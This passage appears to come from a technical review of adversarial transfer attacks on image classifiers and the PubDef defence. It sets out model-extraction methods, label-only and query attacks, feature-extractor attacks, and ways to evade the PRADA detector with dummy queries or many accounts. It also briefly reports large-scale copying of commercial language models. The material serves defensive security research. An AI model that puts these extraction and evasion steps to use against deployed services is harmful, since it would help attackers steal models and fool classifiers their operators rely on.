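PubDef lost little accuracy against attacks from new surrogates on either dataset. The ImageNet test slightly favours PubDef, because the defender had tried attacks from every public model before choosing which one to swap. A new attack algorithm lowered accuracy on ImageNet by almost 8 points. The strongest new algorithm combined momentum with several ways of varying the image and its gradient.

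Attacking several surrogates at once was no more effective than attacking one. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each averaging the logits of one model from every group, and ran all 11 algorithms on them. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the best of these 33 attacks, compared with 88.6% under the best attack from a single surrogate. They left more elaborate ensemble attacks to future work.

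The PubDef paper suggests that the defence may cope with unfamiliar attacks because transfer attacks occupy only a small part of the space of perturbations allowed by the budget. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from different adversarially trained surrogates pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 in the per-pixel group and 0.24 in the ℓ2 group. In three sample images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the perturbations from each of these groups. But each group supplied at most 44 perturbations per image, so they could span at most 44 directions. Perturbations from standard surrogates had an average similarity of only 0.04, so this explanation doesn't account for PubDef's success against them.

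Other groups do not seem to have tested PubDef against newer attacks. The most recent of its 11 algorithms date from 2022, before OPS and FRO, and Liu and colleagues did not attack it with FRO. Ensemble adversarial training also did well against the attacks of its time but later failed against stronger ones from a familiar surrogate, which is a reason for caution. PubDef trains on multi-step attacks and a wider range of surrogates, which may help, but its lower accuracy against new algorithms on ImageNet suggests a similar weakness.

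*MAPE* (2026) applies the same idea to cleaning the input, and has the same gap. It trains a separate network to remove perturbations from several sources, and a defender can place this network in front of different classifiers without retraining it. In its developers' tests with two surrogates and five attacks, it outperformed the defences HGD and LDT on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacks included FGSM and variants of momentum attacks, but not OPS or FRO. HGD is also a low standard, since OPS defeats it almost completely.

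### Attacks outside the threat model

White-box PGD, which uses the model's weights, reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0% when run for enough steps, so PubDef suits only services that can keep their weights secret. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it only against small per-pixel changes, so it gives no assurance against other kinds.

Queries are almost as dangerous if the service has no other defence. The researchers tested PubDef on CIFAR-10 with the Square attack, which relies on the probabilities the target returns. They then added random noise to every input, a defence against query attacks that makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a small change helped. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255:

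| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean, no noise | 1,000 queries, no noise | Clean, with noise | 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

The noise provides most of the improvement, since it raises even the undefended model's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. It also lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7 points, which removes over half of its lead over adversarial training on that measure. With half as much noise, PubDef's accuracy is 92.6% on clean images and 75.6% under attack. An attacker could try to average out the noise by submitting the same image repeatedly, though this would use up queries.

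Returning only the predicted label makes attacks harder, but PubDef still resists them less well than adversarial training does. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels, used 1,000 queries to look for the smallest per-pixel change that would fool each model on CIFAR-10. The average change it found was about 7/255 for the undefended model, 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the adversarially trained model.

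The assumption that attackers can't train a surrogate is harder for a defender to enforce. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined, well-funded attacker could collect and label a dataset, or extract a copy of the target by using its answers as labels. An ordinary private surrogate might do no better than the public ones, because new surrogates had little effect on PubDef. Judging by the tests with missing groups, a surrogate trained in a way the defender hadn't covered could do much more damage. PubDef's code is public, so an attacker could even train a surrogate with the same method. Such a surrogate might work unusually well against PubDef, since robust surrogates work best against robust targets, but the threat model excludes this attack and the 264 tests don't cover it.

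## Building a copy by querying the target

PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who build a copy of the target from its answers to their queries. Such a copy could match the target more closely than any public model does, including in the parts the defender has changed. Researchers have attacked small classifiers this way since 2016. However, attacks built on a copy don't always work well against the target, even when the two models often give the same answers.

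### The substitute method

The method that Papernot and colleagues used against commercial services needs only a label for each query. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. They choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. They query the target for a label for every input in the set.
4. They train the surrogate from scratch on those labels.
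5. They create new inputs by shifting the existing ones along the surrogate's gradients, and add these to the set.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then craft adversarial examples on the surrogate and submit them to the target.

If S is the current set of inputs, step 5 produces

S_next = S ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), for every x in S }

Here F_c(x) is the surrogate's output for c, the target's label for x, and λ is the size of the shift (0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1). The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels there help locate the boundaries between classes. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate learned nothing useful, probably because noise doesn't resemble digits.

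The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, the attacker can shift only a random sample of the set after the first few rounds. Three full rounds followed by seven rounds of 400 new images give 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 images instead of 102,400. Reversing the direction of the shift every few rounds also helps, because repeated shifts in one direction push pixels to the ends of their range.

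The attack on MetaMind's service targeted a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy. One surrogate started from 150 images from a standard test set, and a second started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first surrogate classified 81.20% of test digits correctly and the second 67.00%. The target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images crafted on the first surrogate at ε = 0.3 (about 77/255), which is the error rate given earlier, and 78.72% of those crafted on the second. The attacker therefore needed neither an accurate surrogate nor images from the target's dataset.

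The models hosted by Amazon and Google had a clean accuracy of about 92%. The researchers attacked them at the same budget with two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and simply adds up weighted pixel values. The table gives the target's error on the attacked images, which includes mistakes it would have made anyway:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
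|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sampling and reversed shifts | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which may explain why the simpler surrogate did better with only 800 queries.

The large perturbation budget raised these rates considerably. Against a digit network the researchers trained themselves, FGSM succeeded on 85.22% of images at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) repeated the method in *PRADA*, using 102,400 queries on their own digit networks. At ε = 64/255, FGSM succeeded on 24.4% of images, while I-FGSM, a stronger attack, succeeded on 57.4% using the same copy.

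### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish a copy's accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, from its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target. If the target is right on 95 of 100 images, a copy that is right on all 100 has higher accuracy than the target but only 95% fidelity, while a copy that repeats the target's five mistakes and is right on the rest has 95% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Someone who wants a free replacement for the service cares about accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker should care about fidelity, because more adversarial examples transfer from a copy that matches the target closely.

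Experiments support this only in part. Juuti and colleagues copied digit and traffic-sign classifiers, using about 100,000 queries and different ways of creating new inputs. They then ran targeted attacks at 64/255, which succeed only if the target outputs one particular wrong label. Their agreement score weights rare and common classes equally.

| New queries | Digits, agreement | Digits, targeted transfer | Signs, agreement | Signs, targeted transfer |
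|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Shifts towards random wrong classes | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour changes | not reported | not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On the traffic signs, the copy with the highest agreement produced the least successful attacks. It probably learned from the colour changes how the target handles ordinary differences in lighting, which make up much of the variation in the test photographs. Shifting images towards other classes reveals more about where the target's answer changes, which an attacker needs to know. On the digits, two copies had nearly the same agreement, but transfer differed by a factor of almost four. Part of that gap comes from training, since Juuti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and training time of their own copies.

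They also compared services that return only a label with those that return a probability for every class. With 50 natural images per class and no synthetic ones, probabilities raised the success of untargeted attacks on digits from 48% to 65%, and of targeted attacks on traffic signs from 25% to 35%. The copy's agreement with the target rose by at most three points. A digit that the target labels "3" with a probability of 0.51 is much nearer a boundary than one with a probability of 0.99. A copy trained only on labels treats the two digits alike, which hardly affects the labels it assigns but makes its gradients less like the target's.

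The copy's architecture has a similar effect. Juuti and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and used each design as both target and copy. Of the 20 pairings with different designs, 19 gave weaker attacks than a copy that matched the target. When the target had two layers, attacks succeeded on 64.6% of images with a matching copy, about 19% with a one-layer copy and about 25% with a five-layer copy. Giving the copy more layers than the target almost always maintained or improved its agreement with the target, but usually made attacks transfer less well. The four-layer and five-layer designs were much alike, and either could be used as a copy of the other with little loss of attack success.

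In Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, transfer appears to depend on the surrogate's architecture and to correlate strongly with its accuracy, although they concluded that architecture matters little and that accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer. Across nine surrogate designs, transfer at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the design that matched the target did best. The correlation between accuracy and transfer across these designs is about 0.88. They based their conclusion about accuracy on three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier, where the one with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as two with 71.42%.

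A copy can also agree with the target on most ordinary images but disagree on many altered ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the target's exact training images and settings. Agreement was 93.4% on test images but only 67.1% on FGSM images crafted on the target at 25/255. Even when the copies started from the target's random weights and used its order of training images, agreement on the attacked images reached only 73.6%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors calculate.

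### Recovering the weights exactly

Jagielski and colleagues avoided this limit by calculating the target's weights from its answers instead of training a copy to imitate them. They aimed for functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a copy that gives the same output as the target for every possible input. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

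Here f(x) is the vector of logits, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is on only while its input is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits change linearly with x.

The attacker moves along a random line through input space and looks for points where the logits bend. At each bend, one hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker then measures how the slope changes across the bend for each input value in turn. Only that unit contributes to these changes, so they reveal its weights.

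Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −3 on two inputs, and its output is multiplied by 5. When the unit switches on, the slopes of the network's output along those inputs change by 10 and −15. The attacker learns from the ratio that the second weight is −1.5 times the first. The scale stays unknown, but this doesn't matter because doubling everything that goes into the unit and halving its output weight leaves the network's answers unchanged. Further queries show on which side of the bend the unit is active. Once the attacker has the first layer, the rest of the network is linear and can be solved with ordinary algebra.

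Small numerical errors spoil some of the recovered constants in larger networks. The researchers corrected for this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the remaining values on the target's outputs. They tested this version on digit networks with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, using about 600,000 to 4.8 million queries. Agreement with the target was 100% for the smallest network and 99.31% for the largest. Every adversarial example they crafted on the copies with 20 steps of PGD also fooled the target. The perturbation limits were 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, or about 26/255 and 8/255.

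With a copy this close, the attacker can essentially mount a white-box attack, but these networks were very small. ResNet-50, the surrogate in many experiments in earlier sections, has about 25 million parameters and 50 layers. In a deeper network, this method can't identify which layer caused a bend, and errors from one layer grow in the next. The attacker also needs the raw logits to 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues say that the attack fails if the service perturbs its probabilities, leaves some out or returns only labels.

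### Data, pretraining and queries

For larger networks, the attacker has to train a copy, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on what else the attacker has. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all the CIFAR-10 training images without labels. A copy trained only on images the target had labelled agreed with the target 87.37% of the time after 4,000 queries. With MixMatch, which also trains the copy on its own guesses for the unlabelled images, agreement reached 88.79% after 250 queries and 93.99% after 4,000.

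Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, also used unlabelled images, but trained on them before sending any queries. They compared several kinds of pretraining. An autoencoder learns to compress images and reconstruct them, while a method called MoCo learns to represent altered versions of one image similarly and different images differently. The attacker then queries the target about the images on which the copy is least certain. Zhao and colleagues measured transfer with FGSM after 2,000 queries, counting any wrong answer from the target:

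| Dataset and pretraining | Agreement | Transfer at ε = 0.03 | Transfer at ε = 0.06 | Transfer at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 41.27% | 18.44% | 58.61% | 88.71% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 76.40% | 43.99% | 82.64% | 89.35% |
| STL-10, autoencoder | 36.80% | 7.77% | 19.98% | 73.78% |
| STL-10, MoCo | 74.48% | 12.13% | 32.81% | 77.19% |

Better pretraining more than doubled transfer on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) but hardly mattered at 0.15. A large enough perturbation can make up for a poor copy. The attacker's images also mattered. The attacker used the target's own training images on CIFAR-10, but unlabelled images from outside the target's training set on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The copies in the two MoCo rows have similar agreement, but transfer at the smaller budgets is much lower on STL-10. The targets also differ, so the images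 may not explain the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues report that their attack examples transferred better than those from five earlier extraction methods, by up to 26%.

Zhao and colleagues also copied commercial services, and how often the copies agreed with the originals varied widely. A copy of Clarifai's filter for images unsuitable for workplaces agreed with it on 95.1% of images after 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The filter has only two possible answers, so a copy that guessed would already agree about half the time. For a 43-class traffic-sign classifier hosted by Microsoft, the best copy reached 47.21% agreement after 4,000 queries, even though the attacker had the target's training images. The researchers measured transfer only on models they ran themselves, so these figures don't establish how easily an attacker could fool the commercial services.

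### Copying an adversarially trained target

Adversarial training may make a model slightly easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied standard and adversarially trained classifiers of house numbers by querying them with unrelated ImageNet photographs. After 15,000 queries, the copy of the standard model agreed with it on 57.50% of test images, while copies of eight adversarially trained models reached 59.73% to 65.83%. Most of this difference had disappeared after 50,000 queries, when the copy of the standard model reached 84.84% and the other copies reached 84.62% to 87.37%.

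These targets differ from the robust models in earlier sections. Khaled and colleagues appear to have crafted a fixed set of adversarial images, added it to the training data and retrained the model, rather than generating new images against the current model at each training step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 96.14% to between 96.33% and 96.54%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how easily an attacker could copy a model that had undergone full multi-step adversarial training.

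Khaled and colleagues also conclude that a copy inherits the target's robustness, because copies of adversarially trained models resisted adversarial images better than copies of standard models did. But they say the test images were crafted to fool the targets, and a copy can resist such images simply because it differs from its target. A proper test would use images crafted from each copy's own gradients.

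Papernot and colleagues ran a test of that kind on digit classifiers trained against FGSM. The table gives the success rate of FGSM when they crafted it on the target or on a copy:

| Target's training ε | Attack ε | Crafted on copy, tested on copy | Crafted on copy, tested on target | Crafted on target, tested on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 94.91% | 38.54% | 10.12% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 99.75% | 71.25% | 43.29% |
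| 0.3 | 0.3 | 93.55% | 1.31% | 0.91% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 99.48% | 10.30% | 29.56% |

The copies learned the targets' labels but almost none of their robustness. Against the target trained at a budget of 0.15, attacks from a copy worked better than attacks using the target's own gradients, a sign of gradient masking. Against the target trained at 0.3, attacks from the copy were nearly useless at that budget and did worse than direct attacks at 0.4. An attacker might do better by adversarially training the copy on the target's answers, since robust surrogates work best against robust targets, but neither study tried this.

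### A copy or a public model

These extraction experiments don't directly measure how much an attacker who can download a suitable model would gain by building a copy instead, because none of them also tested attacks from a public surrogate on the same target.

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much a target's answers improve a copy, although they measured agreement with the target instead of transfer. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The researchers trained the same kind of network twice on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, once with the public labels and once with the target's probabilities. Top-five agreement with the target was 95.11% for the network trained on public labels and 96.24% for the copy. An attacker would have sent 1.3 million queries to gain about one percentage point over a network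 much like those anyone can download. The gain in transfer could be larger, since Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities improve transfer much more than agreement. However, in an early PDF-malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues, a surrogate trained on the true labels worked about as well as one trained on the target's answers.

An attacker may gain nothing by copying an undefended model that does a common task. In the PubDef tests, the most damaging attack from a public surrogate left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 0% accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues' attacks from standard public models caused an average error of 85.6% on standard CIFAR-10 targets at a perturbation budget of 8/255, without any queries. The best copy made by Zhao and colleagues reached 44% at about the same perturbation budget after 2,000 queries. Much of that gap may come from their use of one-step FGSM,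 but the comparison gives no evidence that copying was worth the effort.

A copy helps an attacker more when no public model does the same job, or when the defender has trained the target to resist attacks built on public models. PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the worst attack from a public model, but 0% against a white-box attack. A functionally equivalent copy would give the attacker the white-box result. With a copy made by ordinary training, the target's accuracy could fall anywhere between the two, and the PubDef experiments didn't test such a copy.

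## What restricting theft and replication takes from the attacker

A service can make its model harder to steal or copy, but an attacker can still use a public surrogate instead. The benefit of preventing theft therefore depends on how much more damage the attacker could do with the stolen model. Stealing an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier would not help the attacker do more damage, because public surrogates already defeat it completely. Preventing theft matters more for PubDef, which resists public surrogates well but has no protection once its weights leak.

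### Keeping the weights secret

Keeping the weights secret stops an attacker from calculating the target's own gradients, and is easiest when the model never leaves the company's servers. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can reverse-engineer a model shipped to users, and cite work on Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot.

Hardware can leak information about a model even when its weights are encrypted. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of model-stealing research, mentions attacks that infer a model's architecture or weights from power use, electromagnetic signals, timing or the processor's cache. Learning only the architecture can help an attacker, because attacks built on a copy usually transfer better when the copy has the target's architecture.

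### Returning less and limiting queries

Returning only the predicted label prevents the exact weight recovery of Jagielski and colleagues, which needs precise logits, but it is much weaker against an attacker who trains a copy. Juuti and colleagues trained copies of a traffic-sign classifier using only the labels it returned for natural photographs. With only 215 queries, five for each of the 43 signs, 91% of untargeted attacks transferred from the copy to the original. Returning probabilities instead of labels raised the transfer rate by at most four percentage points. The perturbation budget was large, at 64/255, which may explain much of this success.

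Hiding probabilities does more to stop attacks that refine an image by querying the target. Sitawarin and colleagues ran two label-only attacks on ImageNet models, with 1,000 queries per image. Even against the undefended model, the attacks needed an average per-pixel change of between 30/255 and 51/255. That is far above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, though some images may be much easier to attack than the average.

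If the service does return probabilities, a query limit has to be very strict to protect PubDef. The table gives accuracy under Square, the query attack that needs no gradients, without any added noise:

| Dataset | PubDef, 100 queries | PubDef, 1,000 queries | Best adversarially trained model, 100 queries | Best adversarially trained model, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 8.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
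| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 55.9% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | 55.1% | 32.3% | 58.4% | 57.6% |

At 100 queries per image, PubDef is already less accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets. Adding random input noise with a standard deviation of about 5/255 raises PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy at 100 queries to 82.1%, slightly above the adversarially trained model's 81.7% with the same noise.

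An attacker can spread the queries needed to make a copy over many days, then use the copy to attack many images. The 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues used for each commercial model would take eight days under a limit of 100 a day per account, or one day with eight accounts. There is also no agreed number of queries below which copying is harmless. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and list transfer measurements for only 12. The perturbation limits in those measurements range from 0.01 to 0.90 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, so the results are hard to compare.

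### Detecting a copier by the spacing of queries

PRADA, Juuti and colleagues' detector, relies on a regularity in the spacing of attackers' queries. When an attacker shifts every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.1, the new image is at an ℓ2 distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the original, unless some pixels are already at the end of their range. Repeating this produces many queries with almost the same spacing. Distances between ordinary images vary more smoothly and often roughly follow a normal distribution.

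For each new query, PRADA takes the target's label and finds the distance to the nearest reference image with that label among the client's earlier queries. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops those over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = ( Σ aᵢ · d₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to 1 for normally distributed distances. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using ordinary traffic.

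To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated clients who each sent 6,000 ordinary or random images. They divided each client's queries into blocks of 50 and counted a block as a false alarm if it triggered at least one alert. The table shows how many queries each copying method made before detection:

| Classifier and threshold | False alarms | Method of Papernot and colleagues | Shifts towards random wrong classes | Random colour changes |
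|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding photo sequences | 430 | 440 | 440 |

On the traffic signs, the method that PRADA missed at the two lower thresholds also produced the copies that led to the most successful targeted attacks. Its large shifts happened to resemble the natural spacing of the photographs. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught it, but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive photographs of the same sign while approaching it. A traffic-sign service would have to expect such queries.

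Even a low false-alarm rate adds up for a busy client. If the rate is 0.6% per block of queries, and alarms are independent and equally likely for every client, a client sending 6,000 queries would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. That would make it hard to justify blocking clients automatically.

Early detection makes targeted attacks less successful. At about the point where PRADA detects most of these methods, the copy has learned only from natural images. Targeted attacks built on the best copies at that stage succeeded on 6.5% of digits and 16.9% of traffic signs, compared with 39.3% and 84.8% after about 100,000 queries. But PRADA detected copying of the traffic-sign model only after at least 430 queries, twice the 215 that were enough for the 91% success rate in untargeted attacks.

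An attacker can also hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that bring the distances closer to a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues estimated the minimum number needed:

| Classifier and copying method | Useful queries | Dummy queries |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, method of Papernot and colleagues | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits, shifts towards random wrong classes | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Signs, method of Papernot and colleagues | 6,680 | 41,160 |
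| Signs, shifts towards random wrong classes | 6,680 | 19,986 |

Across all the attacks tested, evading PRADA required three to ten times as many additional queries as the attack itself. The real number could be higher, because the tests used suitable distances without creating images to match, and simple attempts to create such images failed. An attacker can evade detection more easily by using several accounts, since PRADA analyses each client separately. Detection is therefore more useful when a single customer has a protected model on their own device and can't open more accounts.

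### Altering the answers

The service can also answer every query but make its answers less useful for training a copy. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) designed such a defence against copiers whose queries look ordinary and may therefore escape a detector like PRADA.

A copy learns by adjusting its weights to match the target's probabilities. If y is the vector of those probabilities and G holds the gradients of the copy's log-probabilities, one row per label, each training example pushes the copy's weights in the direction Gᵀy. The defence, called gradient redirection, returns altered probabilities ỹ that push the weights as far as possible in a direction z chosen by the defender:

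maximise over ỹ: (Gᵀỹ) · z, with ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the total change in the probabilities rather than in pixels, and ỹ must remain a valid set of probabilities. For each label, the vector Gz gives how far adding probability to that label would push the copy towards z. The best solution moves up to ε/2 of probability from the labels with the lowest values in Gz to the label with the highest.

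Suppose the target's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the labels' values are −1, 0.5 and 2, and ε is 0.2. The defence moves 0.1 from the first label to the third and returns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The push towards z rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the predicted label stays the same.

The defender doesn't have the copier's network, so it calculates G on a surrogate and relies on the effect transferring. Mazeika and colleagues trained this surrogate on the copier's own queries, assuming they all arrived before the defender had to answer any. A real service answers queries as they come in, so it would have to keep updating its surrogate.

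In one experiment, the attacker queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with 183,763 related ImageNet photographs. Without a defence, the copy had an error rate of 9%. Gradient redirection raised this to 16.4% while adding one percentage point to the target's error. The best earlier defence raised the copy's error to 12.6% for the same increase in the target's error. When gradient redirection added two points to the target's error, the copy's error rose to 21.5%.

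Smaller changes to the probabilities had less effect. The copy's error was 10.1% with an average total change of 0.2 and 15.5% with 0.5. Customers who use the probabilities, for example to decide when a person should check the result, would therefore have to accept substantial distortion. A copier can also ignore the altered probabilities and train only on the top label. In the experiments, this usually made the copy less accurate at first but limited the damage from stronger versions of the defence.

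The study measured the copy's accuracy but not how well attacks built on it transfer. Papernot and colleagues' digit copies show that inaccurate copies can produce successful attacks, at least at a large budget, so a CIFAR-10 copy with 83.6% accuracy could still be a useful surrogate. But altered probabilities might damage the copy's gradients more than its predictions, which would weaken attacks built on it.

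### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark gives the owner evidence that someone trained a model on the service's answers. One method, published by Sebastian Szyller and colleagues in 2021, returns wrong answers to a small share of queries and keeps a record of those queries and answers. If a suspect model repeats those mistakes, it probably learned them from the service. If an unrelated model had an independent 5% chance of giving each planted answer, the chance of it repeating ten out of ten would be about one in ten trillion.

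The copier has all the planted examples in its training set and may try to remove them. Mazeika and colleagues showed that gradient redirection can instead plant a chosen answer for an image the copier never submitted. However, their test gave the defender full access to the copier's network during training, which a real service wouldn't have.

A watermark leaves the copy just as useful for crafting attacks. The owner also has to query the suspect model to check for the watermark, but a transfer attacker can keep the surrogate on a private machine and submit only the finished images. Watermarks work better when someone sells access to the copy or uses it in a public product. Oliynyk and colleagues add that current law protects models as trade secrets, so owners may lose that protection once a model leaks.

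### Copying of commercial language models

Providers of large language models have reported copying on a much larger scale than in these experiments. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported a separate campaign that month, which used more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

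By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which suggests why limits and detectors that treat accounts separately may fail. The company said it had responded with classifiers to recognise copying, stricter account checks, warnings shared with other companies, and changes to make its outputs less useful for training.

These companies said the purpose was to train competing models. Their disclosures show that copiers can collect answers in bulk, but they are not evidence that anyone has used the resulting models to craft transfer attacks.

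### Surrogates that need no theft

Even if all these measures worked perfectly, an attacker could use a few queries to choose among public models. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a method for this by Thibault Maho and colleagues. A query limit strict enough to prevent copying could still allow those few queries.

The attacker could also train a surrogate on similar data with public labels. A small dataset was enough in the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, but a harder task may need much more. A medical or industrial service with rare training data gains more from preventing copying than one that recognises common objects, because an attacker may have no good substitute for the specialised service's answers.

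Oliynyk and colleagues found that few extraction studies use data from the same field as the target's but with a different distribution, although they consider this perhaps the most practical case for image classification. This shortage makes it harder to tell how much an attacker gains from the target's answers and how much from having suitable images.

### When the target shares a public base model

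Many companies don't train a classifier from scratch. They download a model trained on a large general dataset, replace its last layers and train the new layers on their own images. The finished classifier then has the form

f(x) = h(g(x))

where g is the public part, which turns an image into a list of features, and h is the private part, which turns those features into an answer. If the company leaves g unchanged, an attacker already has most of the target's weights.

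To make the target confuse image x with another image x′, the attacker can solve

minimise over δ: ‖g(x + δ) − g(x′)‖₂, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

If the two sets of features match exactly, f gives both images the same answer whatever h is, so the attacker needs neither the company's training data nor its last layers. A close match will often be enough, unless the difference crosses a boundary in h. The same perturbed image could work against several companies' classifiers if they all use g.

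Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied this kind of attack on image classifiers built from widely used public models. They found ways to identify which public model a classifier came from, and reported highly effective attacks without access to the classifier's internals. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep*, a 2018 poster, describes a similar test on a face recognition classifier for 65 celebrities, which was built from the public model VGG-Face and was 98.55% accurate. The attack didn't require repeated queries, so query limits and PRADA would have had few queries to limit or analyse.

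An attacker may not even need to know the classifier's possible labels. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes attacks that use only the feature extractor. One of them needs no information about the target's labels, and it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise presents an attack that requires knowledge of only the public pre-trained model.

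A shared pre-trained base model may also explain some of the success that researchers attribute to copying. Juuti and colleagues note that earlier studies extracted CIFAR-10 classifiers by starting both the target and the copy from models pre-trained on ImageNet, and benefited from the similarity between the two. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, papers often don't say whether the copy was pre-trained. Researchers could measure how much the target's answers add by using the public base model to build attacks on the target, both before and after training the base model on those answers.

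Retraining all the layers changes g and should make the public version a less accurate guide to the target's gradients. Wang, Yao and their colleagues also proposed training the classifier so that its internal features move away from those of the public model. They report that this resisted their attacks and made the original model harder to identify. A defender using PubDef could include the public base among the surrogates it trains against, although the PubDef experiments didn't test this.

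Robust models have the same problem. If a company downloads an adversarially trained classifier and changes only its last layer, attackers can use the original classifier as a robust surrogate that closely matches the target.

### How likely a leak has to be before secrecy is a poor bet

PubDef does better than adversarial training while its weights stay secret, but worse once they leak. A simple calculation gives the probability of a leak above which adversarial training is the better choice. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how likely these models are to leak.

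Let q be the chance that the attacker has the weights, and w the adversarially trained model's accuracy under a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, PubDef has 88.6% accuracy against the worst public transfer attack and the adversarially trained model has 68.8%. After a leak, PubDef's accuracy falls to 0%. PubDef therefore has the higher expected accuracy under attack if

88.6(1 − q) > 68.8(1 − q) + wq, or q < 19.8 / (19.8 + w)

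The adversarially trained model comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), which reports 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network of the same design, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The PubDef tests probably used the same budget. With w = 58.04, the break-even value is 19.8/77.84, or about 25%, so PubDef is the better choice on this measure if the chance that the attacker has the weights is lower than that.

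If attacks arrive at a steady rate and any leak happens halfway through the model's period of use, only half the attacks can exploit it, so the break-even chance of a leak during that period doubles to about 51%. Replacing a leaked model quickly would raise the break-even chance further, but a new model trained in the same way might still be vulnerable to attacks built on the old one. The defender could add the leaked model to the surrogates used in training, but would have to prepare new attacks to do so.

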